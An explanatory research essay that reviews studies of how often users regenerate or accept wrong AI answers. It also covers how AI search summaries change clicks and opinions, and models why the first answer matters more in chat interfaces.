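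Users have little reason to ask for a second answer when the first is pleasant but wrong, and more reason when it is visibly wrong. One programmer in SWE-chat asked an agent to update a README file, the text that introduces a software project. The agent began running installation commands, so the programmer, who wanted a different attempt, interrupted it and sent the original request again, word for word.

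ChatGPT's records show whether a user refined a reply or regenerated it. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat histories of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They explain that ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree. When a user regenerates a reply, the new one is attached to the same prompt as the old one. A refinement continues the branch containing the first reply.

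### Why regeneration rates are scarce

Anyone with these exports could count the siblings. But researchers usually want a conversation they can read from top to bottom, so they keep one branch and drop the others, as Moore and colleagues did. This removes the regenerated replies and any sign that the user asked for them. Shared links have a similar problem. Yan and colleagues stored each shared conversation as a single ordered sequence of turns.

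Karnam and colleagues used the 825,000 donated ChatGPT turns to study what people talk about, how they treat ChatGPT and who steers the conversation, rather than to measure regeneration. Their basic unit pairs one prompt with one reply. If the donated files have the tree structure that Moore and colleagues describe, they may still contain sibling replies to the same prompt. Other researchers can't check, because the team doesn't share the data with third parties and plans to delete it within three years of finishing the project.

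Providers have a much easier way to find out, since they can count how often people press the button. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), from the chatbot company Chai, defines a retry rate for exactly this purpose:

retry rate = responses that users regenerated at least once / all responses

Chai has used retries as labels for training, but providers seldom release retry figures for general assistants. Moore and colleagues ask companies to give independent researchers anonymised data about conversations that harmed users, which raises hard privacy questions. Publishing a retry rate would raise far fewer, because companies wouldn't have to release any messages. However, the rate wouldn't show whether users compared the two answers, and a few users could account for most of the retries.

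### A rough estimate

Until providers publish their counts, WildChat's bare repeats allow a rough estimate. The share of replies that lead to a bare repeat is the share that get any follow-up, multiplied by the 6.5% of follow-ups that are bare repeats:

| Replies | Share with any follow-up | Estimated share with a bare repeat |
|---|---|---|
| First replies in WildChat | 17.6% | 1.2% |
| All replies in WildChat | 39.2% | 2.6% |
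| All replies in the donated ChatGPT logs | 83% | 5.4% |

This assumes that bare repeats make up the same share of follow-ups everywhere, which is unlikely because refinements make up a larger share as conversations get longer. It also leaves out retry buttons and people who ask again in a new conversation or on another service. But even if counting these doubled the highest estimate, about nine in ten replies would still be the only answer the user got to that request.

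People probably rarely ask for a second answer. The broader claim that they take the first answer and leave fits the brief visits in WildChat, but it doesn't fit regular ChatGPT users very well and is wrong about many people who make designs or write code with AI.

The rates above are averages over good and bad replies, so a low rate doesn't prove that bad answers usually go unchallenged. Suppose one reply in ten is bad and users ask again after 2.6% of all replies. Then 26% of bad replies would get a second attempt if users asked again only after bad ones, but 2.6% would if they asked again regardless of quality. The real figure depends on how often people can tell that an answer is bad.

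## How often do people accept a wrong AI answer?

Experimenters measure how often people accept wrong answers by deliberately giving them bad advice. Psychologists did this with automated cockpits long before ChatGPT existed.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, even when the output is wrong. Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA, and Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied it in the 1990s, as computers were taking over more of the work of flying. They distinguished commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice without checking it or despite information that contradicts it, from omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't flag it.

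Both errors can happen with a chatbot. If the woman with the loan keeps her savings because an assistant advises it, she makes a commission error. If the assistant tells her to repay the loan but leaves out the lender's early repayment fee, and she never checks for one, she makes an omission error.

*Automation*, a paper by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and the map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six.

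Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone. In the same study, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, perhaps because wrong advice at least gives people something to check. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute much of the problem to attention. People look less at the underlying information when a system usually handles a task and other tasks compete for their attention.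 The review found the bias in both experts and novices and concluded that training and instructions can't prevent it, although training did reduce commission errors in the crew study.

### Physicians with flawed advice

Cockpit aids gave short, fixed messages, whereas a chatbot can generate arguments for a wrong answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a test of how this affected 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants in both groups chose to consult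 ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians given flawed recommendations also put the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1% of cases instead of 90.5%. Only three of their six cases contained errors, so their reasoning score probably fell by about 28 points on those three, twice the average loss.

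No group worked without ChatGPT, so the difference between the groups combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice. That makes it a good measure of how much it matters which answer is shown, but it doesn't show what share of physicians accepted the errors. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because everyone had received it.

A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning system on 72 physicians with AI training. All of them could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations on six cases, and the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three. Half of the physicians also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark, meant to set realistic expectations. The second was an accuracy rating for each case, shown with a green-to-red traffic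 light. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the output of three language models from different families.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain is worthwhile, but the interval includes very small effects. The design also can't separate the effects of the two cues, or show whether physicians checked more carefully or simply followed the traffic light. If most of them simply followed it, they were relying on three other AIs instead of the original one, which may still be an improvement.

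### Following ChatGPT on trick questions

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) directly measured how often people accept a wrong AI answer. At the University of Pennsylvania, they gave people seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which contains problems with a tempting wrong answer. In a famous problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. When asked how much the ball costs, many people think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5 cents.

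In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. Every answer came with a short explanation. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

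People without ChatGPT answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access also raised their average confidence to 77.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65.3 for people working alone, even though about half of ChatGPT's answers were wrong.

The 79.8% overstates how often ChatGPT caused people to answer wrongly, because many of them would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. A faulty ChatGPT lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all questions. If it made no difference on questions where people didn't consult it, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points where they did (14.3 divided by 0.528). So people followed about 80 of every 100 wrong answers they consulted, but only about 27 of those 80 made them miss a question they would otherwise have got right.

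Other acceptance rates also need correcting for the mistakes people make without AI advice. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best*, asked 95 people to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. Online participants agreed with 75.5% of GPT-4's wrong labels, but they made the same kind of mistake on 53.6% of such items when they saw no label. Among trained tutors, the figures were 66.0% and 51.6%. The wrong labels led to more errors, but they caused only a minority of the errors that matched them.

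### When people don't follow enough

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) found far less over-reliance. They organised a trivia tournament for 23 experienced players, who worked in teams with AI agents. On one kind of question, the players first agreed on an answer, then saw suggestions from two agents, with confidence scores and explanations, before giving a final answer. When the players had been right at first, they switched to a wrong AI answer only 1.5% of the time. They more often made the opposite mistake, missing 3.7% of their opportunities to adopt a correct suggestion. When one agent agreed with their own wrong answer, they missed 60.7% of their opportunities to adopt the other agent's correct answer.

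The 1.5% covers only questions that players had already answered correctly, including many on which no agent gave a different answer. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, players abandoned a right answer more than 10% of the time. In about half of all cases, the team began with no answer or an unsure one. An earlier version of the paper reports that teams then adopted an AI answer 96.3% of the time, and that the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. Even if the AI was wrong every time a team refused its answer, teams accepted an AI answer in at least 86% of the cases where the AI was wrong.

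That rate is about as high as the one in Pennsylvania, but it did the teams little harm because they had no better answers of their own. Their accuracy rose from 42.8% before they saw the suggestions to 81.7% afterwards. A randomly chosen agent would have scored 59.4%.

Members of the public did much worse with medical advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about an illness and asked what kind of care they needed and which conditions might explain the symptoms. Some discussed the scenario with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The rest used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

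Most of the correct information disappeared somewhere between the model and the user's final answer:

- When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time.
- In conversations with participants, they named one in 66% to 73% of cases, depending on the model. Participants often left out symptoms that the model needed.
- Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers contained a relevant condition. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

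Participants with a chatbot were no better than the others at choosing the right kind of care either. People rejecting good advice doesn't fully explain this, because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation and only 34.0% of those were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

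Two participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other received advice to lie down in a dark room, an error that nobody had planted.

### What raises or lowers acceptance

Expertise protects people mainly when they know the particular answer. The trivia players rarely gave up a correct answer, but they accepted the AI's answer on most of the questions they couldn't answer themselves. The physicians lost 14 points despite their training. In the tutoring study, the trained tutors followed wrong labels less often than the online participants but also overrode more of the right ones, so they were less accurate overall (71.2% compared with 74.7%). The two groups did equally well without AI, so the tutors' experience seems to have made them more willing to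 override the AI without improving their judgment.

In the Pennsylvania data, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers. People whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer they had consulted.

A well-written answer can be convincing for the wrong reasons. When GPT-4 added a written explanation to its wrong labels, the tutors agreed with 75.0% of them instead of 66.0%, and the online participants with 79.7% instead of 75.5%. The trivia players tended to choose explanations that quoted the question or reused its words. The coherence of the reasoning predicted correctness better than these features did. One participant in the medical study explained a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty confident". (Later experiments have tried explanations that argue both sides.)

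Time pressure made people worse at correcting ChatGPT's wrong answers, though no more likely to follow them. In their second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per question. Those participants followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 74.6% for people without a limit. They rejected a wrong answer and found the right one only 6.2% of the time, compared with 19.7% for everyone who consulted a wrong answer across all three experiments. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which explains some of the decline.

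Rewards and feedback made the largest difference. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every question whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed slightly more of the correct answers. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the rewards and the feedback, but the feedback may well have mattered more, because it showed participants ChatGPT's mistakes while they still had questions left to answer.

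A system's track record affects people only if they can see it. During one trivia match, an AI agent interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute that agent. When two agents disagreed, teams picked the right one 27.1% of the time at the start of the tournament and 75.0% by the end. Unlike these teams, most chatbot users aren't told when an answer is wrong, so even long use may teach them little about the chatbot's mistakes.

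### When is it sensible to follow?

Shaw and Nave call the uncritical adoption of AI answers "cognitive surrender", but say it "is not inherently irrational". A person who follows a system that is usually right will sometimes accept a wrong answer, but may still do better than someone who ignores the system.

In the flight simulator, for example, students with the aid made 11.2 more correct responses than students without it on the 88 events it handled correctly, and about 6.2 fewer on the 12 events where it failed. Overall, they made 88.67 correct responses out of 100, compared with 83.68 for students without the aid. If they had kept responding in the same way, the aid would have stopped increasing their correct responses only when it failed on about one event in five. But in an aircraft, one missed warning can matter more than many correct responses.

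Even in the first Pennsylvania experiment, where ChatGPT was wrong about half the time, people with access to it answered an average of roughly 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 46% for people without it. In the tutoring study, GPT-4's labels were right 80% of the time. Neither group reached 80% with its help, so both would have done better by always accepting its labels.

Blind acceptance, though, limits people to the accuracy of the system. They can beat it only by accepting right answers more often than wrong ones. Let e be the share of the system's answers that are wrong, w the share of wrong answers that people accept, and c the share of right answers that they accept. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

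e × w / (e × w + (1 − e) × c)

If people accept right and wrong answers equally often, this comes to e, and their judgement has filtered out nothing. The table applies the formula to the Pennsylvania experiments, for an imagined assistant that is wrong 10% of the time:

| Experiment and condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Errors among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
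| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 8.7% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 9.4% |
| Second, 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | 10.6% |
| Third, no incentives or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 9.2% |
| Third, incentives and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 6.5% |

In most groups, people's checking barely reduced the error rate. With the time limit, it appears to have raised the error rate slightly, though that difference could be chance. Only the group with incentives and feedback removed a substantial share of the errors, and it still let most of them through. Participants in the medical study were similarly poor at separating correct suggestions from wrong ones. Of the medical conditions the chatbots suggested, 34.0% were correct, compared with only 38.7% of those in the participants' own answers.

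Over-reliance therefore means following wrong answers when checking would have been worth the effort, rather than following them often. Whether checking is worth the effort depends on the stakes. Suppose one reply in ten to the loan question contains the $400 mistake, and a few minutes of checking would catch it half of the time. The check is then worth $20 on average (0.1 × 0.5 × $400), so the woman should probably make it. The same check is worth almost nothing for a question about which of two films is longer, so accepting that answer unchecked is reasonable.

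### From the laboratory to daily use

People could accept wrong answers more or less often in everyday use than in these experiments. Researchers planted errors in about half of the answers in the Pennsylvania research and in half of the cases for physicians who received flawed advice, many more than users normally meet. A user whose assistant is nearly always right has more reason to trust it, and so might accept an even larger share of its rare mistakes. But planted errors are often designed to be tempting, which could make acceptance higher in experiments than in everyday use. The Cognitive Reflection Test is an extreme case, because the wrong answer is the one people are already inclined to give.

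Participants also couldn't do some things people do at home. The instructions for the online experiments in Pennsylvania forbade outside help, so nobody could run a search or ask a friend. Asking ChatGPT again didn't help either, because its hidden instructions fixed the answer to each question. Everyone had to answer within the session, while someone with a real loan can put off the decision for a week. Real money or real symptoms would presumably motivate people more than $0.20 or an invented illness, but they would also add worry and urgency, which Bean and colleagues deliberately left out.

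The choice of questions also affects how often people accept an AI's answer. Experimenters choose what participants must answer, whereas people at home tend to ask an assistant about things they don't already know. They are like the trivia teams that had no answer of their own, which accepted nearly every answer the AI gave. The 1.5% rate applies to people who had worked out the right answer before they saw the AI's, and few users do that before opening a chatbot.

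Most of these experiments also used GPT-4o or other models from 2024, which are far weaker than current ones. Better models make fewer mistakes, but none of these experiments measured whether people find the remaining mistakes easier or harder to spot. The best guess is that when users can't answer a factual question themselves, they accept most plausible wrong answers, perhaps around 80%. The rate should be much lower where mistakes are easy to see, such as in code that fails to run.

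## What changes when one answer replaces a list?

In most of the experiments on wrong advice, people had no search results to compare with the AI's answer. For many searches, Google now shows both on one page. Its AI Overview, a generated summary with links to its sources, usually appears above the ranked list. Researchers can therefore compare what people do when they see both with what they do when they see only the list.

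### Clicks on pages with an AI Overview

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) tracked the web browsing of 900 US adults from a representative panel throughout March 2025. They made 91,121 visits to Google's results pages, and about 18% of searches produced an AI Overview.

| What the user did next | Pages with an Overview | Pages without one |
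|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked on a source cited in the Overview | 1% | |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

In the remaining cases, people searched again or went to some other site.

Differences between queries could explain part of these gaps. Google showed Overviews more often for queries that were long, began with a question word, or contained both a noun and a verb. Someone who types "how long to boil an egg" may need only one line of text, whether or not an AI wrote it, while someone who types "facebook" wants to open a website. Pages with Overviews might therefore get fewer clicks even if the Overviews had no effect.

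Chapekis and colleagues controlled for these three features and for each person's habits, and the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when an Overview appeared. The association between Overviews and ending the session depended more on the query. With an Overview, the odds of ending the session were about 60% higher when the query wasn't phrased as a question, but only about 18% higher when it was. The researchers make no causal claim, and three features of wording are only a crude measure of what somebody wants.

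The researchers also downloaded the results pages on April 10 and 11, up to six weeks after the searches. Some Overviews and links had probably changed by then. If someone clicked a result that later dropped off the page, they would have counted the click as a visit to another site, so both click rates may be too low.

### Hiding the Overview at random

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used an experiment to avoid the problem of different queries. They recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer and installed an extension that recorded their searches for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also deleted every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. In both this group and the group that saw Google as usual, over 95% of people noticed no change or weren't sure.

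Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. When it did, people who saw the Overview clicked on outside websites an average of 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 when the extension hid it, a drop of 38%. The share of these searches with no click on an outside website was 72% with the Overview and 54% without it. On searches that produced no Overview, the two groups behaved much the same, which suggests that the extension had no other effect. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen put the drop in clicks at 39.8%.

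Overviews therefore kept someone from opening a website in about 18 of every 100 searches that produced an Overview. Pew's raw figures imply a somewhat larger drop in clicks (47%). The type of query may explain the difference, but the two studies also used samples from different years and counted clicks differently.

The whole effect came from Overviews at the top of the page. Under those, the first ordinary result got 0.12 clicks per search, compared with 0.23 when the extension hid the Overview. Hiding an Overview lower on the page made no difference. Google chose the placement, so differences between queries could also explain this pattern, but the cascade model would predict it if the Overview acted as a new first result.

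People were equally satisfied with Google with and without Overviews, rating it about 4 out of 5 in both groups. Agarwal and Sen conclude that Overviews take visitors from publishers without measurably improving the user's experience. But nobody tested whether participants ended up with correct answers, so the ratings don't show whether the lost clicks would have exposed any mistakes. A list on its own doesn't guarantee much checking either, since people clicked on nothing in more than half of the searches with a hidden Overview. (For all US searches in early 2026, UCLA Anderson Review cites an estimate of up to 68% without a click.)

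An AI answer doesn't always end a search. Lee, Lee and colleagues studied 37,561 readers who searched The Washington Post's website in October and November 2024 (*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, 2026). Some saw the usual list of articles, and others saw an AI answer above it with links to up to five articles. About 21% of searches ended the session in both groups. With the answer, clicks on the ordinary results fell by 21 percentage points, but clicks on the cited articles rose by 14 points, and searching again without opening an article rose by 11 points.

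Newspaper readers presumably come to read articles, which may be why they used the citations so much more than the people in Pew's panel. The extra searches could be further checks on the same question or searches about something new.

### Slanted rankings and slanted answers

Clicks show whether people look further but not what they end up believing. The psychologist Robert Epstein has measured how ranked lists and single answers affect people's preferences. In 2015, Epstein and Robertson reported five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the US and India in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)*. The effect occurs when a search engine ranks pages that favour one candidate above other pages. By their measure, it shifted voting preferences by 20% or more, and they could disguise the bias so that people showed no awareness of it.

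*The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (Epstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to voice assistants and to answer boxes, the short extracts that Google put above its results years before AI Overviews. The 1,736 American participants read short, neutral biographies of two candidates for prime minister of Australia, picked one, looked for information and then picked again. The researchers chose Australian elections because Americans would have few opinions about them.

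In the first two experiments, participants had up to 15 minutes on a simulated Google with real web pages from the 2010 election. In the third, which used the 2019 candidates, they picked questions from a list and heard a simulated Alexa answer them. The researchers report the results as "vote manipulation power", or VMP:

VMP = (V₂ − V₁) / V₁

V₁ is the number of people who chose the favoured candidate at first, and V₂ is the number who did so afterwards. If 100 voters start out evenly split, a VMP of 39% means the candidate's 50 supporters grow by 39%, a gain of 19.5 voters rather than 39. The last column of the table converts the other results in the same way.

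| What participants saw or heard | People | VMP | Voters gained per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased list | 208 | 44.1% | 22 |
| Biased list and a box with the same bias | 213 | 48.7% | 24 |
| Balanced list and a biased box | 119 | 38.6% | 19 |
| One biased spoken answer | 142 | 43.8% | 22 |
| Four biased spoken answers | 153 | 59.5% | 30 |
| Six biased spoken answers | 145 | 65.8% | 33 |

Only the first two rows directly compare a list with and without an answer box. Adding the box to a biased list gained the candidate about two more voters in 100, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.34), although people who saw the box clicked on fewer results. The biased list may already have persuaded nearly everyone who was open to persuasion, so the researchers next put a biased box above a list that alternated between the candidates. That box gained its candidate about 19 voters in 100,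 even though participants spent an average of four minutes searching.

One biased spoken answer swayed about as many people as a biased list did. The two results come from separate experiments with different candidates, so the close match may be a coincidence. Of the people who heard one biased answer, and so had no others to compare it with, only 4.9% reported any bias. Among those who heard six, 40.7% did.

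### How large are these effects really?

AlgorithmWatch's *Watching the watchers* calls the 2015 results strongly exaggerated. It says the measure adds up the effects of favouring each candidate in turn when it should average them or give a range. It puts the individual effects in the most realistic study at 2–4%, which could still decide a close election. Epstein continued to stand by the work, and attached the original paper to his written testimony for a US Senate hearing, *America's Digital Shield* (2023). The 2022 paper uses the same measure, but its worked example shows how many votes a percentage stands for.

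The 2022 experiments also made people unusually easy to sway. The participants had no stake in the election and knew little about the candidates beyond a short biography, and one of the boxes read "Julia Gillard is the better candidate". In the experiment with a balanced list, the boxes changed people's votes without significantly changing how much they liked or trusted the candidates. Epstein and colleagues think this makes sense because the boxes contained so little information. It could also mean that people with no real preference went along with the last recommendation they had read.

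Epstein and colleagues argue that the effect would be larger in real life, where voters might see answers with the same bias for weeks. The effect was larger after six spoken answers than after one, which gives this some support. But real voters also hear the other side from friends, opponents and the news, unlike the participants who heard only biased answers.

### One list under two summaries

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, used a more restrained design and found smaller effects. They showed 2,004 US adults a mock search results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, with four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Most participants also saw an AI summary of about 100 words, either at the top of the page or in the middle.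 GPT-4o wrote each summary from the results on the page, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

The summaries therefore contained no information that the list lacked. Even so, the summary of benefits made people's attitudes more favourable by 0.38 points on a six-point scale, and the summary of harms made them less favourable by 0.40. Each shift is modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, but showing one summary rather than the other makes a difference of almost 0.8 points in readers' attitudes.

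The summary of harms also made people less willing to consume the product or support the practice, while the summary of benefits had no clear effect on their intentions. Moving a summary from the middle to the top of the page changed attitudes slightly but had no detectable effect on intentions.

Participants couldn't click on the results, so even those who wanted to check the summary could only read the headlines and short descriptions. They also hadn't chosen the topic, and they answered the questions right after reading. The experiment doesn't show how long the effect lasts, or how strong it would be for someone who searched for raw milk because they were thinking of buying some.

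### Narrow questions

Users influence what they see by how they word a question. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants, which found that people tend to choose search terms that lean towards what they already believe. Leung and Urminsky then randomly assigned people to opposite search terms, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad", and measured how far apart their beliefs were afterwards.

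They did this with Google results and, in another study, with answers from ChatGPT 3.5 to the same queries. The table gives the gap between the two groups in standard deviations:

| Topic | Google results | ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|
| Future gas prices | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Nuclear energy | 1.39 | 0.50 |

The ChatGPT column has the larger number only for crime, so a single answer isn't always more persuasive than a list. ChatGPT's replies acknowledged the opposing view, which may have softened them, whereas a search for "nuclear energy is bad" can return a whole page of criticism. The comparison is loose because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to Google or ChatGPT.

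In a study of 130 people, half searched Google once for the health effects of caffeine and half searched twice, choosing their own words each time. Afterwards, the beliefs of people who searched twice were at least as closely tied to their prior beliefs as those of people who searched once. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people can look further and still find similar information.

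Changing what the system returned worked better. Leung and Urminsky asked people to find out how thinking ability changes with age. Some got search results for their own query, while others unknowingly got results that covered both sides. The broader results raised the average rating from 3.28 to 3.88, with higher ratings meaning a more positive view of ageing minds. The researchers then compared two chatbots, one instructed to give the most relevant answer and the other to cover several perspectives at the same length. The average rating was 3.40 with the first and 3.98 with the second.

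The gain was about 0.6 points in both formats, and people found the broader information just as useful and relevant. So a single answer can broaden someone's view about as much as a list can, if the provider designs it to. The experiments show that people's beliefs changed, but not that they became more accurate.

### Different sources, and different answers on the next try

An AI answer may draw on different sources than the search results below it. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) collected Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash for 11,500 queries in December 2025. They measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sources two lists share divided by the number of distinct sources in both lists combined.

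The average similarity between an Overview's sources and the ordinary results was 0.18. At that level, two lists of ten sources would have about three in common. The Overviews and Gemini, both made by Google, were even less similar, at 0.11. Ordinary search engines can also have little overlap. By a related measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, Google's ordinary results were less similar to Bing's than to Google's Overviews.

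The researchers also ran 100 of the queries twice at the same time, with the same settings. The similarity between the sources in the two runs was 0.78 for ordinary results, 0.66 for Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. For lists of ten, that is roughly nine, eight and six sources in common. Trivial edits to a query, such as changing "what is" to "what's", affected the Overviews most.

When the sources changed more, the wording of the answer tended to change more too. Grossman and colleagues compared the words in the answers, not their conclusions, so it is unclear how often two runs contradicted each other. When an answer changes, the reader sees only the new version, whereas someone reading a list of ten links still sees the other nine if one changes.

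On debate questions, such as whether governments should restrict meat consumption to limit global warming, 33.4% of Overviews began with a yes or a no, compared with 5.6% of Gemini's answers. Another Overview named Jake Paul the winner of his boxing match against Anthony Joshua hours before it took place. Only one of its several cited sources, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said that he had won. Readers could have discovered this by opening the links, but in Pew's data people clicked on a cited source in only about 1% of visits.

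Generated answers may also express less doubt. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared several systems' answers to 11,000 real search queries. Tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text when OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini answered from memory, 1.5% when it searched the web first, and 1.0% in Google's Overviews. Words that express certainty also became less common, at 1.0%, 0.7% and 0.5% respectively. These counts support the paper's conclusion that adding search removes hedging, but not its claim that search preserves confident language.

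Reduced hedging matters more in a single summary than in a list. Two contradictory headlines in a list show readers that sources disagree, even if both sound certain. Readers of a summary learn about the disagreement only if the text mentions it.

### When there is no list underneath

Chat assistants often give links, but they don't usually put a ranked list under the answer. Agarwal and Sen's experiment included a third group in a similar situation. Their extension sent this group's searches to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. The group made 0.36 clicks to outside websites per conversation, compared with 0.52 per search for people who used Google as usual. They clicked on nothing in 70% of conversations, compared with 60% of ordinary searches. The gap may be wider per question, because one conversation could contain several questions.

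However, many people in this group uninstalled the extension or found a way around it, and those who stayed were less satisfied than the other groups. They hadn't asked for a chatbot, and people who open one by choice may trust it more and ask it different questions.

In the other experiments with search pages, researchers changed or removed the answer and left the list in place. A chat assistant keeps the answer and removes the list, which won't necessarily make the effects larger. A balanced list didn't stop a one-sided summary from changing opinions in Xu and colleagues' experiment, or a biased answer box from changing votes in Epstein's, so the list may not have protected people much. It probably protects them better against factual mistakes, since one contradictory headline can raise a doubt.

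For many requests, no list could do the same job, either. If the woman with the $10,000 loan used a search engine, she would find general articles about debt and savings and have to apply them to her own figures, which an assistant does for her. If the assistant gets the answer wrong, the closest thing to a better link further down the page is another candidate response, which she hasn't seen. None of these experiments showed people two candidate responses side by side and compared the result with showing only one.

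## How much more does selection matter when one answer is read?

Without an experiment that compares showing one answer with showing two, a simple model can give a rough idea of the difference. The model below is an illustration, not a published result, and some of its numbers are guesses.

Suppose a request has two candidate answers, one good and one bad, and the user sees one of them first. Three probabilities describe what the user does:

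- a is the chance that a user who sees the good answer accepts it.
- b is the chance that a user who sees the bad answer accepts it.
- c is the chance that a user who rejects the first answer goes on to see the other.

If the good answer comes first, the user ends up relying on it with probability a. (Nobody in the model returns to an answer they have rejected.) If the bad answer comes first, the user gets the good one only by rejecting the bad one, reaching the other and accepting it, which has probability (1 − b) × c × a. The stake of putting the good answer first is the difference:

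stake = a − ac(1 − b) = a[1 − c(1 − b)]

The term in brackets is the share of its users that the good answer loses by coming second. If c is 0, the good answer loses all of them. If c is 1, the stake is ab, which is also the loss in the cascade model when a bad result pushes a good one into second place.

### A list and a chat

Let c be the chance that an unsatisfied user reads on. Set it to 0.9 for a ranked list, as in Chapelle and Zhang's best-fitting model of searchers, and to 0.2 for a chat. Suppose everyone accepts the good answer 90% of the time. Suppose also that discerning users accept the bad answer 20% of the time and deferential users accept it 80% of the time, about as often as people in the first Pennsylvania experiment followed ChatGPT's wrong answers.

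| Users and display | Bracket | Rely on the good answer if it is first | Rely on it if the bad one is first | Stake per 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning, list | 0.28 | 90 | 65 | 25 |
| Discerning, chat | 0.84 | 90 | 14 | 76 |
| Deferential, list | 0.82 | 90 | 16 | 74 |
| Deferential, chat | 0.96 | 90 | 4 | 86 |

The choice of first answer matters more for deferential users than for discerning ones, in both lists and chats. Moving from a list to a chat triples its importance for discerning users, who would have checked other results. For deferential users, the same move multiplies its importance by only about 1.2, because most of them would have stopped at the first result on a list anyway. The choice matters about as much for discerning users of a chat as for deferential users of a list.

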